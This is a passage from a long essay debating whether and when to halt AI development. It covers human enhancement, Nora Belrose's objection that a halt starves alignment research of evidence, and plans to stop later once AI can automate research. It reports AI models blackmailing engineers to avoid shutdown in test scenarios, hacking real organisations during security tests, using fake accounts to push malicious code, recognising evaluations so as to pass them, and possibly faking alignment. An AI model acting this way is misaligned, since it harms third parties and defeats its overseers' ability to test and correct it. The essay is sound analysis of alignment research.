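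Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Yudkowsky ranks it second among the world's most important projects, after preventing superintelligence and ahead of "superbabies". But nobody has a method that works well. A participant in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* had paid under $150 for a device that passes a weak electric current through the scalp, and thought it probably did nothing. The participant had more hope for ultrasound aimed at particular brain regions, but expected the early trials to go to patients with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. Editing genes is harder in an adult than in an embryo, because the adult's brain has already grown.

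Emulation would also start with adults. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a project lasting about 15 years and costing some $500 billion. Davidad, who proposed the plan, estimated the cost of the scanning. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Technicians would slice the tissue and swell it to eleven times its size in each direction so that microscopes could pick out fine detail, leaving about 1.9 cubic metres to scan. One microscope would need around six million years, so finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes, costing $120 billion at $200,000 each. Scanning with very bright X-rays might cost only $3 billion, but researchers would have to infer the chemistry of each connection from its shape, and nobody knew whether they could.

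Even a successful scan might not produce a researcher. Davidad said that an upload made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. By his account, Yudkowsky thinks this would make such an upload useless for reducing the danger, and Davidad no longer pursues the idea. These estimates date from 2023, when his list for a billion-dollar budget included finishing the emulation of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

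Emulation would also be hard to reconcile with a halt. One critic in the discussion estimated, by multiplying a series of guesses, that running a single upload would take 300,000 times the computing power of GPT-4. If that is even roughly right, emulation would need the chips that MIRI's draft treaty would have governments monitor. The participants also worried that the research would help people build AI modelled on the brain, which a halt is supposed to prevent.

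If Anyone Builds It calls enhancement the most promising of several options but does not present it as certain to work. Yudkowsky and Soares think it deserves far more investment than it gets, and they advise humanity to pursue more than one path that does not involve AI. They invite people who dislike enhancement to support a halt anyway and argue about enhancement afterwards.

### The case for starting on theory now

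Theorists could reasonably answer that both can be done at once. A halt would leave proof-based work legal, and enhancement mainly needs biologists, so mathematicians would not speed it up by giving up their study of agents. If gene-edited children are thirty years away, today's theorists would lose thirty years of work by waiting for them.

Their successors could use whatever they produce. Einstein built general relativity on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854 and others had developed since. An enhanced theorist in the 2050s would likewise be better off with existing definitions, theorems and well-documented failures. Some of this work would be wrong, but people good at spotting errors could discard those parts. Logical induction is one result that might last, since even people who doubt its importance can check the proof.

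Founding a field and building on it also seem to take different skills. When Yudkowsky declined to give hints, a reader objected that many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived the basics of quantum mechanics, yet did useful work once they had learned them. On this view, the present state of alignment theory does not show that ordinary people cannot do it, especially when so few have tried. A commenter on MIRI's update noted that students commonly spend five or six years on a bachelor's and a master's degree, and wanted the field to try training people for that long before giving up on them.

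I think Yudkowsky's best reply would be that theory has a hidden cost.

If today's researchers produced a theory that looked finished, governments and companies eager to resume would have an excuse to end the halt, and the outcome predicted by the hundred-years guess would arrive early. This is a reason to control how people use a theory rather than to stop them working on one. Theorists could publish for their successors while governments agreed not to restart based only on the work of unenhanced people. Both camps could then use the same halt for decades, though they would still disagree about whether a theory from ordinary researchers could ever be good enough to end it.

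### Would enhanced people share ordinary values?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as "pre-aligned" because someone modestly smarter than Einstein would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI trained to sound human may have quite different motives. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* goes further and treats a sped-up copy of a person as proof that a stronger mind can share a weaker one's goals almost perfectly. It concedes, though, that the copy might scheme against the original if the original forced it to work constantly.

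Being human is little guarantee that enhanced people would treat others well, however. One reader told Yudkowsky that the usual warning about creating a second, more capable species fits enhanced people better than it fits AI. People have often shown little compassion to animals they consider less intelligent, and history has many examples of people mistreating one another. In a discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, a participant argued that large differences in power have always led to abuse, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever before.

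How serious this is depends on the route. Gene-edited children would grow up in families and could not copy themselves. An upload could run at many times human speed and make thousands of copies of itself, so a flaw in one person's character, or damage from a poor scan, could spread quickly. Volunteers for a procedure that destroys the original brain might also be unusual people. One critic of Davidad's plan expected dangerous fanatics, while others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers and people who were already dying.

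Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They would choose people who were visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and put them in a carefully designed institution. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the same human institutions that Yudkowsky does not trust to recognise good alignment research. Judging character over a lifetime may be easier than judging a theory of superintelligence, which gives the plan some advantage, though less than the word "pre-aligned" suggests.

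### Years or decades

Enhancing researchers first would be slow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it cannot run alongside AI development, and that even a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. Gene-edited children could start this work in the late 2050s at the earliest. A halt beginning in 2027 would have to last at least thirty years before they started, and perhaps forty or fifty in all. Only a good method for enhancing adults, or an emulation that could learn, would make the halt much shorter.

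Nobody can give a comparable estimate of how long theory would take. Ordinary researchers might finish in ten years, or never, and Yudkowsky guesses that they would wrongly believe they had finished. Anyone who agrees with him should accept the longer halt, because extra years of work by unenhanced researchers would not prevent that mistake. Someone who agrees with Kaarel would treat enhancement as a backup, worth starting early because it takes so long, but would not extend the halt for it once a sound theory existed.

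The expected length of the halt also matters. If a halt began in 2027 and collapsed after ten years, the oldest gene-edited children would be about seven, while theorists would have had a decade to work.

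## The objection that a halt would cut alignment research off from its evidence

During a halt, researchers could experiment only on existing models. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available, that this limit would make alignment research worse during a pause. Her objection applies more strongly to a halt, which could last far longer.

### Belrose's argument

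Belrose thinks alignment advances through a feedback loop, as engineering usually does. Researchers measure how a system behaves, choose a correction, apply it and measure again. One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants.

During a pause, researchers could run this loop only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align "pretty well". She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. Once a system behaves well, good and bad methods score about the same on it, so researchers can no longer tell from tests which ones to keep.

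People could still trick GPT-4 into writing harmful things, but Belrose did not count this against its alignment. She borrowed a comparison from alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described a human assistant trying their hardest to do what an employer wants. If a swindler fooled that assistant, it would not show that the assistant was disloyal.

Finally, Belrose expected that without new evidence, plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy. She thought this had happened before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. Yudkowsky described almost the same failure in his hundred-years guess, but he would address it by making researchers smarter, while Belrose would have them keep experimenting.

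Belrose did not share MIRI's fear of where the experiments would lead. She expected AI to improve gradually, so that each new system would be only a little stronger than one developers had already tested, and the older system could help them check the newer one. She also thought AI systems were easier to correct than people or animals, because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. A secret plan to kill people would have to be somewhere in those numbers and would not improve the network's score in training, so she expected gradient descent, the usual training method, to remove it.

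### Does alignment advance only when AI does?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers a stronger version of the objection, in which progress on frontier models is the main cause of progress on alignment. New models give researchers more capable systems to study, and may eventually do some of the research. If that is right, halving the speed of AI development would roughly halve the speed of alignment research, and the extra years would add little progress on alignment. A government that wanted to build AGI before its rivals could treat this as a reason to hurry.

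Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each developer has a safety range, meaning the most capable AI it could handle safely, and a capability frontier, meaning the most capable AI it has built. The danger comes when the frontier moves past the range. Safety tests can warn a developer that this is about to happen. In Belrose's terms, the right correction is sometimes not to build the next model, and the warning is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. Much of alignment research consists of such tests, so a race makes that research less valuable.

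Faster development also leaves less time to study each model. If a new generation arrives every six months instead of every year, researchers have half as long before the next one replaces it, and they know less when models reach any given level of capability. Better models would also do little to speed up the political remedies that some of the dangers need, such as an agreement that keeps the loser of an AI race from starting a war.

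This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that a halt would be better than slow progress. A halt would let researchers study the existing generation of models for as long as they liked, but they would have no newer models to study. This is worthwhile only while they can still learn from the existing ones.

### How far evidence carries over

The objection also depends on how well findings about one model apply to stronger ones. If they held up to superintelligence, researchers could learn what they needed from existing models, and a halt would do little harm to their work. If they did not carry over at all, newer models would not help either, because lessons from the last harmless system would not apply to the first dangerous one. This is close to MIRI's view. Belrose's argument requires something in between, where findings hold for the next generation or two and researchers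 then have to renew them.

There is some evidence that findings do carry over from one model to a somewhat larger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. But that is a modest difference in size, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults.

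Faults that nobody can measure yet are a bigger worry. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, agrees with Belrose that most current models are "pretty well aligned". It still expresses serious worry, because developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem, where they can read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong. Once the work becomes too complex for people to judge reliably, developers lose the feedback they need to correct the models. The misaligned models found so far were also bad at hiding their misalignment and often wrote out their reasoning openly.

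The author worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. This would reward a model for gaining money and influence, and could produce one that pretends to be aligned so that training doesn't change its goals. In early 2024 the author estimated a 20–25% chance that this would become a catastrophic problem. Almost two years later nobody had really encountered it, because developers had done so little training of that kind.

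Belrose's supporters could take this as proof that researchers need newer models. The essay instead suggests building "model organisms", models given a deliberate fault so that researchers know what a good test should find. The author thought existing models were just about capable enough for a study of long tasks. A halt would therefore not rule out research on faults that have yet to occur naturally. However, a model that learns to run a business also becomes more capable, so a strict halt might forbid the experiment. A deliberate fault may also behave differently from one that training produced by accident.

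### What older models can still teach

Developers can read every number in a network, as Belrose says, but they mostly don't know what the numbers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn how little developers understand their own systems. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

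Researchers can still make surprising discoveries about very old models. Interpretability researchers long puzzled over InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, in which one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. It persuaded much of the field to stop studying neurons directly and to train a second model to separate the concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. He blames the mixed responses on ordinary design problems in the network's later layers, made worse by weak tools. He finds that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret after standard improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

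Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, a false idea persisted for years while larger and larger models appeared, and a second look at an old model helped to correct it. That counts against Belrose's fear that researchers need a supply of new models to discover their mistakes. But the design improvements came from people who were trying to make networks learn better, so ordinary progress in AI provided part of Cammarata's evidence.

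### Did the findings of 2026 need newer models?

A fairer test is whether someone with more time could have made recent alignment findings on an older model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault that Anthropic had reported the year before. In fictional scenarios, AI models from several companies sometimes did plainly wrong things to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

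The team worked mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the scenarios, so neither could have read about the test, which made them better subjects than a newer model.

The obvious remedy, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

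The team then tried examples that looked nothing like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI has nothing to gain from behaving badly. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the lookalike scenarios. The advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, whereas the lookalike scenarios improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. In another experiment, the team used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

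None of these remedies required a more capable model than the ones the team used, but researchers would have had less reason to look for the fault if they had only had chatbots to study. Kutasov and colleagues traced the fault mostly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. That training had been enough when people mainly used models for chat, but not when models began to act on their own with software tools. A pause in 2023 could well have delayed the discovery, while a halt in 2025 would have left researchers with everything they needed to fix the fault.

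Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how well the methods will work as models become more capable. Tests on old models cannot settle this. The team also does not fully understand why some of the methods work. Researchers could investigate the reasons during a halt, and a good explanation might help them predict how the methods would perform at larger scales.

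Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in Sonnet 4, so researchers didn't need the latest models to learn this much.

Lindsey also reports a change that only newer models could have revealed. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have relied on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so the change weakens one of the best ways of studying alignment.

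*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar case with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

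Anyone limited to older models might have missed this. But the feedback loop begins with measurement, and in this case a more capable model made the measurement unreliable. The case also weakens Belrose's argument about gradient descent. Training can adjust every number in a network, but only to improve the score. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them already scores very well, so training is unlikely to change it much.

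Better instruments may help, and researchers can develop them on models they already have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in English, and another copy to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The second copy can succeed only if the description contains information about the snapshot. In Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. That finding required a model capable of doing this, but the method also gave increasingly informative descriptions of Claude Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model.

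### Were the models already well aligned?

Belrose's objection relies on her judgement that the models of 2023 had little left to fix. Later testing gives reason to doubt how far that judgement extends. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

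These incidents were rare. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. By these figures alone, "pretty well aligned" might still be a fair description.

That is harder to say about Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)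 describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. These runs don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the task was to break into something and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

Belrose could not dismiss these cases as she dismissed jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to trick the models into misbehaving. She might reply that the models were only trying too hard to do what the testers had asked, but few employers would want an assistant who deceives strangers to finish an errand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own operational security and two faults in the models' alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

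None of this refutes what Belrose wrote about GPT-4, which people mostly used for conversation, but it does show that good behaviour in a chatbot was a poor guide to how later agents would behave. That supports her complaint about a pause in 2023, because researchers with only GPT-4 would never have seen Mythos 5 do this. It also makes the objection much weaker against a halt that began now, because researchers would still have plenty of faults to study in models that hack real companies and recognise when people are testing them.

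During a halt, researchers might even make better use of the evidence they already have. Anthropic had described both alignment faults in the reports it published with earlier models, so it knew about them before the incidents but had not fixed them. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether some newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being evaluated. Releasing another model would not settle that disagreement, but a reliable way to detect when models are aware of being evaluated without saying so might.

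### What theorists would lose

Agent foundations depends less on new models than any other alignment work does. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, proved their theorem about logical induction without using a trained network.

But Belrose's worry about false ideas applies especially to this kind of work, because a proof cannot show that its definitions fit any real machine. If Cammarata is right, the idea of superposition misled researchers who could examine real networks whenever they liked. Theorists who work without data have even less evidence that could show them they have chosen the wrong concepts.

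Existing models could provide some of that warning, though perhaps not the most useful part. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes current models as still largely drawing on characters learned from human writing. Its author expects models to become coherent agents, with goals they pursue over long periods, only after much more training on long tasks. Agent foundations is largely about such agents. If the author is right, today's models are a poor test of the theory, and a halt is meant to prevent the training that would produce a better one. MIRI would reply that a strong, coherent agent with unknown goals is far too dangerous to build, even as a test. A small agent trained for study and kept to narrow tasks might be safe enough, but theorists would then have to show that their results also held for large, strong agents.

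## The proposal to stop later, when AI can do the theory

If a halt began today, people would do most of the alignment research during it, with whatever help existing models could give. Some researchers who agree that alignment needs more time would rather halt later, when AI systems can do most of the work. They think a month of automated alignment research could be worth many months of human effort. But AI development would have to continue until then, which is what MIRI most wants to prevent.

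### Why a later stop might achieve more

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, distinguishes two plans. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, in which people would work on alignment or human enhancement, or find ways to extend the pause indefinitely. Plan C applies if the world never agrees to a pause. If the leading companies take alignment seriously, they stop together when their systems are on the brink of superintelligence. They use those systems for alignment research until a more careless rival is about to overtake them, then release a superintelligence, hopefully an aligned one.

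Alexander calls this "burning the lead", and gives leads of two and six months as examples. He admits it is dangerous and would much prefer Plan A. He argues against a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which holds that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop now, whether or not anyone else does. He fears that unilateral stops would ruin Plan C while adding little or nothing to the chances of Plan A.

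Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also wants AI to do much of the research, because he thinks human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". He still sees a need for restraint, arguing that even if AI systems do nearly all the work, it matters how long they have to do it. He also disagrees with campaigners who want the field to mostly abandon technical work. He thinks learning how to make automated researchers safe is worth a serious effort even if alignment is very hard.

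Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, preferred an international pause in two years to one now. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, he tentatively estimated that a pause would do more good, "plausibly by 10x", once AI could help substantially with the problems the pause was meant to solve. He thought the world could pause only a few times, and that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He still preferred an immediate international pause to the world's present course.

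Davidson was comparing agreements between governments, in a discussion about improving the long-run future rather than about agent foundations, but his ratio gives a sense of what Plan C would have to achieve. At ten to one, a six-month lead would be worth five years of a halt that began now, and a one-month lead ten months. The ratio might be higher for systems on the brink of superintelligence, but nobody knows how much higher. If governments could keep a halt going for thirty years, the ratio would have to be sixty to one for a six-month lead to match it.

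### The race before the stop

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that companies must move fast to get a lead before they can use it up. He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as open racing, since both assume that the good people are ahead and should reach dangerous AI first.

Alexander once argued that people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest debate that, unlike violence, work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Buterin argues that racing fails Alexander's own test, because any company that believes in its own virtue can give the same reason for speeding up. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that his first choice remains a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among safety-minded companies.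 Alexander accepted that the companies might fail to arrange even that.

Much of this disagreement is about what rivals will do. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example in which two countries are able to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the other country is certain to rush, but raises it by forty if the other country holds back.

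Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so a hunter who expects the others to leave is better off catching a hare alone. Similarly, countries that expect their rivals to race can cause a race by acting on that expectation. Carlsmith adds that the example fails if one country does not believe in the danger, because that country will rush regardless of what the other does.

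The lead may also be very short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is in effect already following a version of Plan C and will probably have less than a month of lead to use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Anthropic could hope for a lead close to that only if its American competitors stopped too.

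Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, thinks short leads are a reason to continue AI development. He argues that safety precautions require money and time, so only a company with a lead can adopt them, and that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, the AI company that attacked MIRI's case as unfalsifiable, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

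A company could find out whether its rivals would follow it by pausing first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which one company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody else stops. Irving thinks Alexander's argument fails against this kind of pause. He also warns that a promise to stop only if others do is harder to keep than it sounds, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors.

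The two plans may conflict less than Alexander fears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with him that a global pause may never happen and that people should prepare for that. But he expects that most reasonable calls to stop would help both plans, though not equally. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments could use such tools for an early stop or a late one.

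### MIRI's reply

MIRI warns against waiting for AI to solve alignment, because a system that is too weak will not solve the problem, and one that is strong enough may be too misaligned to trust with it. Plan C depends on a period between these stages when AI can find the answer and is honest enough for people to use it.

In their draft treaty paper, Scher and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone should wait for such a period. They want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because AI far beyond human ability might then follow within months or a few years. They note that existing models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Like Yudkowsky, they expect the hardest problems to appear only when nobody can undo a failure.

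A company that planned to stop at the last safe moment would also have to recognise that moment. The paper quotes independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033, and says nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous abilities. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that the shift to automated research may be gradual, with no obvious point at which to stop. Enforcing a halt could get harder in the meantime, as hardware spreads around the world and the chip supply chain becomes less concentrated.

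MIRI's objection is weaker than it looks, however, because an AI could be good at research without being able to take over. It could be superb at mathematics and poor at long-term deception. Its honesty also matters much less when a computer can check its work. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof regardless of the model's motives. The objection is strongest for work that people have to read and judge for themselves.

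*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a strategy post that also supports an early stop, argues that opponents of an international stop should compare it with what will happen by default, not with an ideal agreement reached later with the help of smarter AI. Davidson would prefer a pause now to the default, but he worries that a badly timed pause might use up the chance of a better one.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about stopping badly, and that stopping dangerous AI soon is vastly more important than avoiding stopping too much. She compares those who fear that development would never restart to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If she is right, starting a halt two years early would be a much smaller mistake than starting it too late.

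### Would AI speed up the right research?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose work on decision theory has influenced agent foundations, replied to Davidson in the forum exchange by asking why there should be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent for a later one and give people time to build the inspection systems. They could also use that time to make the next AI systems better aligned and better at the subjects that matter most, which would make the later pause more productive.

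Dai also expects AI to accelerate mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people well before it accelerates philosophy. Developers train models on huge amounts of data, or on tasks where they can quickly and easily check whether the model succeeded. Philosophy and long-term strategy offer neither. AI might even slow philosophy down, by producing plausible arguments faster than people can find their flaws, or by flattering people about their bad ideas.

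Davidson expected a different order. He guessed that AI would speed up philosophy less than mathematics and programming, but more than experimental science, because scientists have to wait for experiments while philosophers need only thought, which AI can supply in bulk. He thought AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy so far, but accepted that AI will not speed up philosophy at all if it cannot do it properly. He also worried that if people saw nothing useful come out of an early pause, they would be less willing to agree to another.

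The results of agent foundations are theorems, which a computer can check, but its questions often begin as philosophy. How much the field would gain from waiting depends on whether the mathematics or the philosophy is holding it back.

### The evidence of 2026

The evidence from mathematics is very strong. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge steered the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the day after its release.

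Twelve days after that release, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. An invariant subspace is a part of the space whose vectors all stay within it when the operator is applied. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, describes how an internal Anthropic model showed that the answer is no by building an operator with no such subspace.

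AI has also done well at alignment research when it had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues set agents to work on ten known faults, and the agents found training methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. For each fault, the agents could try a method, measure the result and try again.

AI models do much worse at deciding which idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported that two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

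If each pair counts once, a score of 60% is about 55 correct answers out of 92, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25. So the models may never have had much judgement, and 92 pairs are too few to show that the newer ones are worse. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap between models and humans. The labels are also open to question, since Yudkowsky would say that most experts cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones either.

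The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reported that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

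They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That fault would be especially damaging under Plan C, where a company with a month to spare would need AI to help judge a large number of AI-written proposals.

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, drew a related distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians really want understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. In many subjects people can use a result they do not understand, but someone deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence needs to know why the theory behind it should hold for that machine.

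### Proving theorems and finding definitions

Both of Anthropic's results answered questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have agreed ever since on what would count as a proof. Choosing the right definition is a different task that no checker can do.

The early history of computer science has a good example. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Proving that no such procedure exists required an exact definition of "procedure". Alonzo Church proposed one, which the logician Kurt Gödel found unconvincing. Then in 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. This persuaded Gödel, because Turing had started from what a person does when calculating on paper. Church's and Turing's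 definitions have been proved to cover exactly the same procedures, but no proof could show that either captured what people had meant by the word.

Agent foundations mostly needs work like Turing's. Theorists do not agree on what a correct answer to Emmy's question about the five-dollar bill would be. The goal of making more diamond raises the same difficulty, because no one can prove that the goal stays the same until someone defines what that would mean.

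A few of the field's problems are closer to ordinary mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein described fairly precisely how an agent with a shutdown button should behave, so a theorist could formalize their conditions and ask a model to find an agent that meets them. A proof that no such agent exists would also help, because theorists would know they had to give up one of the conditions. The problem of trusting a smarter successor also has a precise core, in Gödel's theorem.

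The skills of finding definitions and proving theorems overlap somewhat. A long proof often needs new concepts, and the operator in Claude's paper is an object nobody had managed to describe before. But those concepts could be tested by whether they led to an answer, while theorists looking for the right definition of a goal have no stated conclusion to aim at.

A machine that proves theorems quickly could still make the search for definitions much faster. After Garrabrant and colleagues settled on their criterion for logical induction, they had to prove which of the properties they wanted followed from it. A theorist today could write down a rival criterion, ask a model which properties follow from it and perhaps have the answers the same day. A model might also quickly find problems such as the proof that leads an agent to take the smaller bill.

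This would give theorists some of the quick feedback that Dai says philosophy lacks. They would still have to write the list of properties themselves, and a definition could have every property on it and still fail in a way nobody had anticipated.

### What a halt now would leave theorists

Some AI models can already prove major theorems, and MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using current AI, so theorists would start the halt with far better tools than they had when MIRI changed its strategy in 2024. Companies could also run existing models on the chips they now use for training.

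So the point Davidson wanted to wait for has largely arrived for the part of agent foundations that consists of proving things. His remark about GPT-4 may well be right, but it has little bearing on a halt in which theorists could use Claude Fable 5.2.

Alignment researchers would not automatically have access to the models during a halt. The model that settled the invariant subspace problem was internal to Anthropic, and a halt might keep it there. Scher and colleagues wrote about preserving "current, safe AI applications" in 2025, before models had broken into real companies during tests. A government frightened enough to agree to a halt might not want the strongest of those models in general use. Carlsmith thinks the most extreme proposals for a halt can overlook this difficulty, since they have to leave room for the alignment research the halt is meant to allow.

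The remaining case for delaying a halt depends on whether models' judgement will improve along with their mathematical skill. If the next generation will be much better at choosing definitions and spotting bad arguments, halting now would leave theorists for decades with models that do both poorly. If judgement does not improve, companies that delay will get stronger provers and more dangerous agents but will be no better at deciding what to prove. The 2026 results lean towards the second possibility, though they come from two small sets of tests over a few months.

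Dai would use a first pause to build AI that is competent at philosophy and strategy, and would end the pause only when that was done. This would avoid having to wait for that competence to appear during a race. But it would mean training models to reason better about almost everything, which a halt as strict as MIRI's might forbid.

Until somebody manages it, a very small number of people will have to supply the judgement. Dai once wrote that Amanda Askell, of Anthropic, was the only philosopher he knew of who worked on alignment or closely with alignment researchers. A few dozen theorists with automated provers could soon have more theory than they could read. They could leave checking the proofs to software, as the Lean community did with 17 million lines, but they would have to read every definition themselves.

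## Why agent foundations has been slow

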